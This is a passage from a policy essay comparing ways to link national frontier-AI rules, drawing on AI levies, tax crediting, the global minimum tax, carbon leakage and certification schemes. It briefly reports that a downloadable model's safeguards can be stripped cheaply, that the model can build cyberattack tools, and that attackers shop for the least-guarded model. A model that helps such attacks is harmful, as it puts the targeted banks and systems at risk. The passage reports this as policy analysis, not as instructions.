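The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Bernie Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, would have the Treasury adjust the bill's 10²⁵ threshold every year to account for more efficient training methods, which would normally mean lowering it. Ansari, by contrast, cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, because growth in training runs keeps bringing more models over it. Each change makes sense for its purpose. The Sanders adjustment is meant to keep the threshold at a fixed level of capability, while a higher EU threshold would keep the rules on the most advanced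 models of the day. If two linked governments adjusted their thresholds for these different reasons, they would soon no longer share one.

Training compute is still a decent way to decide which developers to examine, because few companies can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. But it is a poor way to judge which of two models is more dangerous. This weakness matters more for a levy meant to charge developers for the risks they create than for a compute report, which only starts an inquiry.

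### Levy proposals

Congress has several proposed AI levies before it. Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax tokens or AI revenue, on 6 August, and it was referred to two committees, according to the U.S. Congress. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, notes that the act would cover companies that develop, modify or sell access to large models, and would include sales between related companies. For models with published weights, where nobody sells access, the company running the model would pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

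Sanders's bill would collect shares instead of cash. An AI company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company. The bill would apply to companies with AI receipts above $200 million from data centres, computing hardware, large models or advanced robotics.

Two other proposals would tax data centres. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas wants a charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, and expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. Senator Ron Wyden has circulated a plan to tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators.

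An electricity tax comes closest to a levy on compute, and governments could collect it using existing meters. But a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would hardly restrain anyone. The 72-day run above would use about 49 million kilowatt-hours, for a tax of roughly $490,000. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, the run costs about $69 million, so the tax adds 0.7 percent.

A levy high enough to slow training would also shrink its own base. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use has this effect, and that one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. They describe a compute tax as falling on the training that improves models. Whether that is an objection depends on the tax's purpose, since a government worried about dangerous models might want less training.

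Governments elsewhere haven't settled on what to tax either. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes one specialist who was open to a token tax and another who would rather extend value-added tax to more digital services.

American critics worry most about where data centres will be built. According to Leddy, the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours neutral taxes, said that the Wyden plan and a related bill would not reach data centres outside the United States and might drive investment abroad. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute shares the concern about blocking data centres, but he predicts that companies would build them in the United States even without today's subsidies. If he is right, a modest levy might not drive much investment abroad, though a levy of 10 or 20 percent could.

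### Crediting a levy paid abroad

A developer based in a country that charges a 20 percent levy on compute spending might spend $1 billion on compute in another country that charges 10 percent. It would have paid a levy of $200 million if it had spent the money at home. The total it pays now depends on how its home country treats the foreign levy.

| Home country's rule | Paid abroad | Paid at home | Total | Gain from moving |
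|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link; charge the full rate on all spending | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million | –$100 million |
| Payment abroad settles the matter | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Credit the payment abroad | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million | $0 |

Without a link, the developer pays twice on the same compute, which discourages it from using foreign data centres even when they are cheaper or cleaner. If paying abroad cancels the levy at home, the developer saves $100 million by moving. The credit is the only option that gives it no tax reason either to move or to stay.

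The second rule is most like the mutual recognition of licences and has the same flaw, which is that developers end up using the laxer regime. Carbon markets avoid this because trade brings their prices together. But a tax rate doesn't rise when more companies pay it, so every developer that can pay 10 percent instead of a higher rate will do so. A country that taxes data centres on its own territory and ignores its developers' spending elsewhere gets the same result without signing an agreement. The American data-centre proposals would work this way.

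A credit also gives the host country, where the chips are, a strong reason to raise its levy to the home country's rate. If the host raises its rate from 10 to 20 percent, the developer still pays $200 million in total, but the second $100 million goes to the host instead of the home country. Under the second rule, the host has a reason to cut its levy to attract more data centres.

If the host charged 25 percent, the developer would pay $250 million despite the credit, since few finance ministries would refund another country's tax. If the host charged 10 percent instead, a rival based there would pay only that rate on the same compute. The credit therefore removes the gain from moving the chips but not from moving the company's headquarters.

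The two countries would also have to agree on which payments earn a credit. The EU's carbon border levy, which faces the same problem, lets importers deduct a carbon price paid where the goods were made, but only if it was a tax, fee or allowance charged on greenhouse gases under a scheme to reduce emissions. For AI, a tax on all data-centre electricity would presumably earn only a partial credit, because some of that electricity is used for video streaming. American proposals also differ on what counts as an AI data centre. According to the Tax Foundation, one test in Congress is whether AI accounts for at least 20 percent of a building's use, while Sanders's bill also covers some sites based on their power capacity and cooling. If one government instead took half of a company's shares, there would be no annual payment for the other to credit.

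If countries counted compute the same way, each could express its levy in dollars per 10²⁴ operations, and officials could compare a token tax with an electricity tax. They would still have to watch for governments that collect the levy and return it as a subsidy, which Gollier and Tirole feared might happen under a common carbon price.

### What climate economists concluded about linking taxes

Economists have studied a version of this problem in climate policy. *Linking Policies When Tastes Differ* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2010) argues that governments could link very different policies, including taxes and some kinds of regulation, by extending the crediting approach of the Clean Development Mechanism. For example, a country with a carbon tax could exempt a company from tax on one tonne of emissions for each tonne of cuts it paid for abroad.

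Crediting a quantity in this way is different from crediting a payment. A tonne of emissions cut abroad offsets a tonne emitted at home, so a country with a carbon tax can accept the credit and lose only revenue. AI has no obvious equivalent, because paying someone in another country to cancel a training run doesn't make a developer's own model any safer. An AI credit can therefore prevent double taxation and stop companies from chasing low rates, but it can't offset risk as a good carbon credit offsets emissions.

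Mehling, Metcalf and Stavins (2018), in *Linking Heterogeneous Climate Policies (Consistent with the Paris Agreement)*, concluded that trading systems, taxes and performance standards can be linked through recognition and crediting, and that only technology standards can't. They also described "soft" linkage, in which governments agree to keep their carbon prices equal or within a band, without exchanging credits. This avoids most of the accounting. If two countries kept their AI levies between 15 and 20 percent, a developer with $1 billion to spend could gain at most $50 million by moving, even without a credit. Groups of countries could have different bands, which might accommodate poorer members.

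There is little evidence for these designs. Ranson and Stavins discussed Metcalf and Weisbach's work but left tax links aside because political and business interest was mainly in linking carbon markets. The best evidence on levies that take account of tax paid elsewhere comes from company taxation.

### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, aims to make large multinational companies pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. It covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million. More than 135 states backed the plan in 2021, and each then had to pass its own law.

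The tax works much like the credit. If a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it owes another $100 million, leaving aside an exemption for some income from local production. The country where it earned the profit can collect this top-up. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it, so a low-tax country that refuses to collect mostly gives the money to other countries.

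Low-tax countries have responded as the levy example would predict. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains in revenue. Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. John Vella, an Oxford tax specialist, cautioned that companies would want to see how the rules settled, so more could still leave.

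Early results from other countries are also encouraging. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosted the negotiations, compared companies just above and just below the revenue threshold. Those covered by the tax paid higher effective rates in 2024, and the OECD found limited evidence of any effect on jobs or investment, Thomas reported for Reuters. The OECD estimated that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion that year. Using a separate model of longer-term effects, the OECD (2026) estimated that differences between countries' effective tax rates would shrink by 19 to 25 percent and profit shifting would fall by 23 to 45 percent.

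One year is a short test, and companies near the threshold may behave differently from much larger ones. The 2024 figures also predate the United States' exemption. President Trump withdrew from the plan in January 2025, objecting to "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income", and the administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-ups to American companies, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The exemption came on 5 January 2026, when the 147 countries and territories in the OECD's negotiating group agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) presented it as a foundation for stability.

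Milin and Georges explain the system's terms in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, written for a group that campaigns against tax havens. American multinationals no longer owe top-up tax to third countries when a low-tax country fails to collect it, but they still owe any top-up tax that the low-tax country itself charges. The United States is the only country to qualify so far. Others may apply in 2027 and 2028, and a review by 2029 will look for unfair advantages and more profit shifting.

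In effect, the other countries made a generous equivalence finding about American tax law. The US minimum on foreign profits is 12.6 to 14 percent and applies to a company's combined foreign income. Milin and Georges give the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. Its average rate is 10 percent, so under a 15 percent minimum on combined income it owes $10 more. If the minimum applied in each country separately, it would owe $15. Combining the income therefore lets the company use high taxes in one country to shelter profits in a tax haven. Milin and Georges think the criteria simply mirror existing US policy, but they still prefer this outcome to the collapse of the tax or the threatened retaliation.

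The global minimum tax shows that governments can make a top-up system work across dozens of countries and that low-tax countries will join when they would otherwise lose the revenue. But governments had agreed on a common rate and a common definition of profit before any country applied the tax. Proposed AI levies have no common rate or common definition of what would be taxed.

A US exemption would probably do more harm to an AI levy than to the minimum tax, because American companies build a large share of frontier models. In the earlier example, a developer spends $1 billion in a country where the levy is 10 percent. A European developer whose government charges 20 percent, with a credit for the host's levy, pays $200 million in total. An exempt American rival in the same data centre pays $100 million. The host could charge both of them 20 percent, as countries can still do with their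 own top-up under the minimum tax. But because of the exemption, that would cost the American company another $100 million, and it may have chosen the host for its low rate.

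## Countries and developers outside the links

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so a link without either country would leave out most of the activity its members worry about. Links between carbon markets also leave out most of the world's emissions, but this matters less because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. If linked markets produce a tenth of world emissions and cut them by 20 percent, world emissions fall by 2 percent, as long as emissions elsewhere don't rise in response. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, finds strong evidence that the EU's carbon market has reduced EU emissions with limited economic disruption, even though the market covers only about 40 percent of them.

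### Sums and weakest links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total amount of a shared good is often not the sum of what each person contributes, although economists had assumed it was. Emission cuts do add up, but if each landowner on an island maintains one stretch of a sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, and extra height elsewhere achieves nothing. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure.

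AI risk can depend on either the combined precautions of all developers or the precautions of the least careful one. If the danger is that a developer somewhere makes a bad mistake, each developer that takes more care reduces the risk, much as each emission cut reduces climate risk. The risk of deliberate misuse depends more on the least careful developer, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can try several models and use the one with the poorest safeguards.

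Countries have less reason to free ride in the weakest-link case. In the earlier example of ten countries, each country gives up 3 units by adopting careful rules, and the last to decide gets 9 by staying out but only 7 by joining. If instead each country gets 10 when all ten adopt the rules and nothing otherwise, the last to decide adopts them, because it gets 7 by adopting and 0 by staying out. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which participants free rode least in the weakest-link case, as this reasoning predicts.

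Two things can still go wrong. First, a country that expects another to stay out will stay out too, since joining would mean giving up 3 and gaining nothing. Second, a country that values safety at only 2 will refuse whatever the others do, and each of the other nine then loses a gain of 7. They could easily pay it the extra 1 it needs to break even. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, found that coordination among unequal countries fails without such payments, and that with them inequality may even help. Governments disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so the case of unequal countries is probably the more realistic one.

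### An example with five jurisdictions

Suppose each of five jurisdictions has a 1 percent chance per year of causing an AI catastrophe that would harm all of them. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 4.9 percent. If four of them link their rules and halve their risk to 0.5 percent each, the total falls to 3.0 percent. But if risky work then moves to the fifth jurisdiction and raises its risk to 3 percent, the total returns to 4.9 percent, the same as before the link.

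The outcome depends mostly on how much of the risk that the four remove turns up in the fifth.

| Share of the removed risk that reappears | Yearly risk in the fifth jurisdiction | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3.0% |
| A quarter | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Half | 2% | 3.9% |
| All | 3% | 4.9% |
| One and a half times | 4% | 5.9% |

The link helps in every case except the last two. The last case could happen if developers were more careless after moving than they had ever been at home, perhaps because nobody in the new country was monitoring them.

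The example also assumes that the five jurisdictions are equally risky. Suppose one has a risk of 3 percent and the other four have 0.5 percent each, so the total is again 4.9 percent. If the four low-risk jurisdictions link and halve their risk, and no work moves, the total falls only to 4.0 percent. If the riskiest one instead links with three of the others, the total falls to 2.7 percent. Leaving out the riskiest jurisdiction therefore makes a link much less effective at reducing total risk than leaving out a typical one.

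When risks are this small, the total is close to their sum, which is why partial coverage works fairly well in the example. It works less well if the danger is greater. If each of the five had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, halving the risk in four of them would lower the total only from 97 to 84 percent, because the fifth would still have a 50 percent chance of causing one. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses such "weaker-link" cases, which lie between those where contributions simply add up and those where only the weakest counts. People who think catastrophe is likely therefore have more reason to insist on including everyone.

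Risk in the four linked jurisdictions might halve because developers test more, or because the most dangerous projects have moved elsewhere. The jurisdictions' statistics would look equally good in both cases, so their governments could easily misread them.

### How much carbon has leaked

Climate policy has provided about twenty years of evidence on this kind of movement, and the findings are mixed. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reports that studies of what actually happened have mostly found limited leakage. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* describes one such study, which used confidential central bank data to compare foreign investment by German companies inside and outside the EU carbon market. For the vast majority of companies in the market, the study found no resulting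 increase in investment outside the EU.

Other researchers have found some leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), a systematic review, reports that studies found it in electricity trade between US states and in companies' investment decisions under the EU market and China's pilot markets. The evidence on trade in goods was mixed. In the forecasting studies reviewed, leakage was lower when caps covered more of the world's emissions, so leakage should fall as a link grows.

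The most worrying estimates come from studies of the Kyoto Protocol, which did not limit emissions from China or the United States. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that countries with binding targets increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent. In a separate paper, they estimated that Kyoto cut emissions inside the countries with targets by 7 percent but did not lower their carbon footprints, which also count the emissions from producing imported goods. But China's exports were booming in the same years for many other reasons, which makes Kyoto's effect hard to isolate.

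Umweltbundesamt attributes the generally low carbon leakage to low carbon prices, government measures to prevent leakage, and the difficulty of moving a factory. AI differs most on the last point, because a company can send a model's files abroad in hours and train the next model in any data centre that has enough chips and will accept the job. Frontier rules have also cost little to follow so far. If AI leakage is low today, low compliance costs may be the reason, as in the early carbon markets, and stricter rules could increase leakage.

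### Where the chips and models are

The supply of chips limits where developers can go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. This leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

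Frontier model training is even more concentrated. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg used Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute.

The risky fifth jurisdiction in the example is therefore more likely to be the United States than a small tax haven. If Europe, Britain, Japan and Canada linked strict rules on training, a developer that wanted to avoid them would go to the United States, where most of the chips already are. A strict American law would be much harder to escape, because no other country will have the capacity for all that training for at least several years.

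China is more important than its share of computing power would suggest. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, and roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025 came from smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Chinese developers have nevertheless released some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

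### What companies do when one market is stricter

Documented cases of developers leaving strict jurisdictions are rare. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers might move to countries with fewer rules and set off a race to the bottom, but he gives no example of a developer that has moved. He also thinks a single global regulator is unlikely and wants governments to recognize each other's core safety standards, which is close to the linking approach.

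The evidence is better on whether companies keep products out of strict markets. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research centre GovAI, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of those 68 cases mainly to regulation.

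The main obstacle was data-protection law, especially the rules on using personal data for training. Britain and the EU have similar laws, so GovAI attributes the EU's higher figure to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. MLex reported that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

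Most of these delays probably mattered little. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, and the EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Delays also became rarer. GovAI found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that companies delayed or withheld in either market.

By the middle of the year, US export controls, such as those on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, may have been a bigger obstacle to Europeans' access to AI models than their own regulators were. A European licence would not have helped, because a recognition agreement cannot make a model available abroad if its home country blocks its export.

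### Whether large markets raise standards or competition lowers them

A company that has to meet strict rules in a large market may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Other governments may then copy the rules, since their companies already comply. This spread of rules is called the "Brussels effect". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted it for parts of the AI Act, such as the rules on systems that manage workers. It predicted no such effect for outright bans, because a company can obey a ban by withdrawing the product only from Europe.

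The EU has plenty of leverage over developers. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). ChatGPT alone had more than 180 million users in the EU in September (何, 2026, *歐盟監管枷鎖拖累AI發展 企業採用率未達標且三成新創外移*), and few companies would want to give up that many users to avoid a safety report.

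Data protection is the best precedent. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies around the world still use the language of the EU's data-protection law in their privacy policies. The policies showed little influence from the AI Act, which only Mistral, a French company, mentioned explicitly. But privacy policies are a poor place to look for the effects of a safety law, and the study appeared before the Commission could fine companies under the Act.

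Whether European rules change products elsewhere depends on how easily a company can treat Europe separately. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to give rivals equal access. The European Commission replied that nothing in the law prevented the launch and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026). In either case, Apple could withhold the feature in the EU without changing it for customers elsewhere.

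Safety tests are harder to confine to one region. If a developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons in order to sell it in Germany, the results apply to the same model in Texas. The developer could still knowingly leave a weakness unfixed outside Europe, but its lawyers might object.

People who expect competition to lower standards can cite the EU's recent changes to its AI Act. Researchers quoted in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describe the changes as a "partial retreat" before the EU had fully implemented the act. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argues that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter without making its companies competitive.

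The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of EU technology rules, has reportedly claimed that about 30 percent of the EU's most promising young companies have moved away, mainly because of regulation. The figure is not limited to AI companies, and companies also move to be near American investors and customers, so it is weak evidence about the effects of AI safety rules.

So far, competition between countries seems to have changed laws more than it has led developers to relocate. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) predicts that governments will face a trade-off between companies escaping their rules and a patchwork of conflicting rules, and that this may push governments into clubs of like-minded countries. A link could help members resist pressure to weaken their laws, because each would know that its closest competitors had the same rules. It would not reduce competition with countries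 outside the link, which is the competition European politicians mention most.

### Downloadable models

American companies now use downloadable Chinese models on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint investigation of the practice in November. According to IANS's report on the investigation, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

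Both companies run or adapt files that they obtained for free. They told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A regulator that looked for imports, contracts or payments would therefore miss this use. A licence recognized by another country would not cover it either, unless the law also placed duties on the companies that run the models.

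The committees' Republican chairs want American alternatives to Chinese models, and their report reads partly as an argument for those alternatives. They accept that running the Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. An assistant that answers questions about a holiday rental also poses little threat. But criminals can download the same model files, which is a problem for a system of links.

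According to the report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that was too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea's AI law targets developers and offers little protection against an attacker who already has a model's files.

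The weakest-link problem applies here, because if every American and European model refuses to help with an attack, the attacker uses one that doesn't. Restraint by American and European developers still gives defenders months to fix their software before a comparable model becomes downloadable. Five months is enough to repair many systems, though probably not old hospital equipment.

Beijing might narrow the gap for its own reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions would stop new releases from spreading, but existing copies would stay in use.

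### A link without the United States or China

If the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea linked their AI rules, they could share the work of testing models, set the same conditions for sale and add up compute reports from data centres on their territory. A developer that refused those conditions would lose all five markets instead of one. By Epoch AI's figures, however, the five members would host at most about 18 percent of the recent additions to the world's computing power, and American companies own some of that.

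The members could not inspect a training run in Texas or Hangzhou, prevent the release of a Chinese model's weights, or stop a company that never sells a dangerous model from using it internally. Their access to American models would still depend on the US government, as Britain's testers found this year.

The link might do the most good through its conditions for sale. In the version of the example with one large outsider, the four small jurisdictions lower the total risk from 4.9 to 4.0 percent by halving their own. If their conditions for sale also led developers in the outsider to cut its risk by a fifth, from 3 to 2.4 percent, the total would fall to 3.4 percent, with most of it still coming from the outsider.

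### Whether a treaty without them would do better

A treaty among the same countries would cover the same chips and developers, so it would leave the same gap. It could do more to keep members from loosening their rules, and a common standard would stop developers from getting a licence in the laxest country and using it in all the others, but it would probably take longer to agree on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, notes that coordination doesn't require identical rules but does depend on covering the actors and activities that create the hazard. By that standard, which countries take part matters more than whether they link their rules or sign a treaty.

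The Kyoto Protocol is a discouraging precedent because it was binding and still seems to have moved some pollution to countries outside it. Its rules for taking effect would also be awkward to copy. If an AI treaty took effect only once its members hosted a set share of the world's computing power, any threshold above about 28 percent could not be met without the United States. A lower threshold would let the treaty start without it, but members would restrain themselves with no assurance that the largest developers would do the same.

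Links may work better than a global agreement for involving Taiwan. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The company's sales records could therefore help governments check compute reports. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that the hardware supply chain is so international that verification will probably need cooperation across borders. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognize it as a state, so a UN treaty would probably exclude it. A regulator in Tokyo or Brussels could make a working arrangement with its Taiwanese counterpart much more easily.

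A treaty is the better choice if negotiating it would bring in the United States or China. American and Chinese officials might attend a conference on common limits even if neither country would accept the other's licences. If both countries are certain not to join, the others would probably gain more from linking their conditions for the sale of AI systems soon than from spending years on a treaty with the same members.

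## Combining links with a common minimum standard

Governments can combine links with a global agreement. They could agree on a short list of minimum rules for frontier AI, write the rest of their laws separately, and accept approvals from any country that meets the minimum. Civil aviation already works this way. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of China, whose aviation law accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the requirements for them meet or exceed the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

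A common minimum would keep the laxest country from setting the standard for all the others. In the earlier example, three countries licensed models up to danger ranks 8, 14 and 17, and because they recognised each other's licences, 17 models went on sale in each. If all three agree to license nothing above rank 10, at most 10 models go on sale. The strictest country still has to admit the models ranked 9 and 10, which it would have refused.

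A single body that all regulators trusted could also save work. If ten regulators each examine the other nine before accepting their approvals, they carry out 90 examinations, while the shared body would need only ten. The FDA took five years to assess Europe's medicine inspectors.

### Informal alignment first

In *A balance of bottom-up and top-down in linking climate policies*, Green, Sterner and Wagner propose building a global carbon market in small steps. Governments would first use memoranda of understanding to align their practices before signing a formal agreement. Rich countries would link their markets next, because they tend to have capable regulators and similar costs of cutting emissions, and similar costs mean less money would flow between them. Early links might limit how many foreign allowances companies could use, and would include terms for ending the link.

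Global talks would continue throughout, producing targets and timetables for judging the national markets and perhaps model terms for links. Small "linkage clubs" of governments would settle the details among themselves.

One of their warnings concerns partners that plan over different periods. The EU's cap was then due to fall every year indefinitely. A partner that had fixed its own cap for only a few years could later choose a looser one, knowing that the EU had already committed itself. AI laws with expiry dates would create a similar problem. If Britain relied on the testing programme in the 2025 Senate bill, the programme could end after seven years, leaving Britain with no new American results to accept.

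A treaty can support links without regulating them closely. *Facilitating Linkage of Heterogeneous Regional, National, and Sub-National Climate Policies* (Bodansky, Hoedl and colleagues, 2014) recommends that the coming Paris climate agreement support links but keep detailed linking rules out of its core text, where governments would find them hard to change with experience. The paper also describes a way to link markets with different allowance prices. If a foreign allowance costs $10 and a domestic one $25, a company that hands in the foreign one could pay the $15 difference to its own government. An AI regulator could similarly accept a partner's test results and ask the developer only for the tests that the partner didn't require.

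The incremental plan takes little to start, and Britain and Canada have roughly reached its first step with their AI security partnership. Its weakness is that it relies on willing partners and has no means of bringing in a government that prefers to stay out.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would put pressure on such governments through trade. Their proposal has five steps:

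1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. A group of states creates an International AI Organization, which works with those regulators to write minimum standards.
3. The organization examines each country's AI law and its ability to enforce it. It certifies the country as a whole and leaves individual companies and models to the national regulator.
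4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries.
5. After a transition period, the organization may require countries to have these trade restrictions in their own laws before it certifies them.

In one version, national regulators would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train models with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country without the staff for this work could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still impose any penalties itself.

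The fifth step is meant to solve a common problem with treaties. Punishing a government that breaks the rules takes political effort, and each member would rather leave it to the others. If every certified country already has the trade restrictions in its law, they apply automatically, and a government that wants to spare an offender must first get the international rules changed.

### Models from aviation, shipping and finance

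ICAO audits national aviation authorities and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an airline. The American FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The International Maritime Organization audits governments in much the same way, and ports may turn away or detain ships from countries that fail.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, checks both what a country's laws require and whether its authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. An AI organization would also need to assess outcomes, because a country could easily copy a model law and never enforce it.

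International bodies can also help countries that fail an audit. After ICAO found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until the country resolved it.

### Where certification could fail

The automatic trade restrictions could break up the system if a major member left. If the United States joined and later withdrew, the other members would have to ban American AI products or lose their own certification. Few could do without those products, so the members would probably drop the requirement. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. The global minimum tax has had a milder version of this problem, since its members exempted American companies when the United States threatened retaliation.

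Great powers also agree less about AI than about aviation or nuclear weapons. All the established nuclear powers want to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which helps the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do its work. In AI, a government might use inspections to learn what a rival's best companies can do. The proposal would therefore leave company inspections to national regulators, but the people writing the standards may still need secret information. To set a sensible compute threshold, for example, they have to know how much developers have improved their training methods.

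The IAEA protects secret intelligence by limiting access to a few staff and punishing leaks. An AI organization could do the same, or a government could recommend a standard without explaining why it was necessary. Other governments would have less reason to accept an unexplained standard, especially from a rival.

A certificate would also be better evidence of a country's regulatory competence than of any particular model's safety. The FAA would presumably have passed a general audit in 2017, the year before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could build a dangerous system for its armed forces without losing its certificate.

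Trager and colleagues hoped governments could agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, the signatories of the September 2026 declaration asked UN members only to explore creating an international institution.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) estimated how much trade pressure a climate agreement would need. In his model, club members charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and assumed that each would join only if it gained. He tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

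| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Members without a tariff | Tariff needed for full or nearly full success | Emissions cut if every region joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | None | 2–3% | 9% |
| $25 | None | 2–3% | 18% |
| $50 | None | About 5% | 36% |
| $100 | None | More than 10% | 72% |

In one of his examples, all the other rich countries have joined at a price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by charging tariffs on the countries still outside. That gain disappears once everyone has joined, but any country that left then would face tariffs from all the others.

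The club fails at $100 because the tariff stays the same size while the cost of membership grows. Nordhaus suggests that a country as large as China or the United States, acting alone, might choose a carbon price one-tenth of the world's ideal price. Joining would then mean raising its price from $2.50 to $25, or from $10 to $100 in the stricter club.

The earlier example of ten countries shows the same effect for AI rules. When careful rules place a burden of 3 on each country, the last to decide gets 7 by joining and 9 by staying out. If each of the nine members can impose a loss of 0.5 on an outsider, the country gets only 4.5 by staying out, so it joins. But if the burden is 6, it gets 4 by joining and stays out despite the penalty. Trade pressure may therefore be enough to make countries accept incident reports and basic testing, but not a long pause in training.

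Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that governments first change trade law to permit the tariffs. Both are large assumptions, and he warns that a badly justified club could damage the world trading system. His model also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage would be unlimited. He thinks that with such a threshold, many different groups of countries could keep the world safe, and membership might keep shifting among them. The AI catastrophe some people fear is closer to this case, so they can learn little from his tariff rates about how large an AI penalty should be.

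### What could replace the tariff

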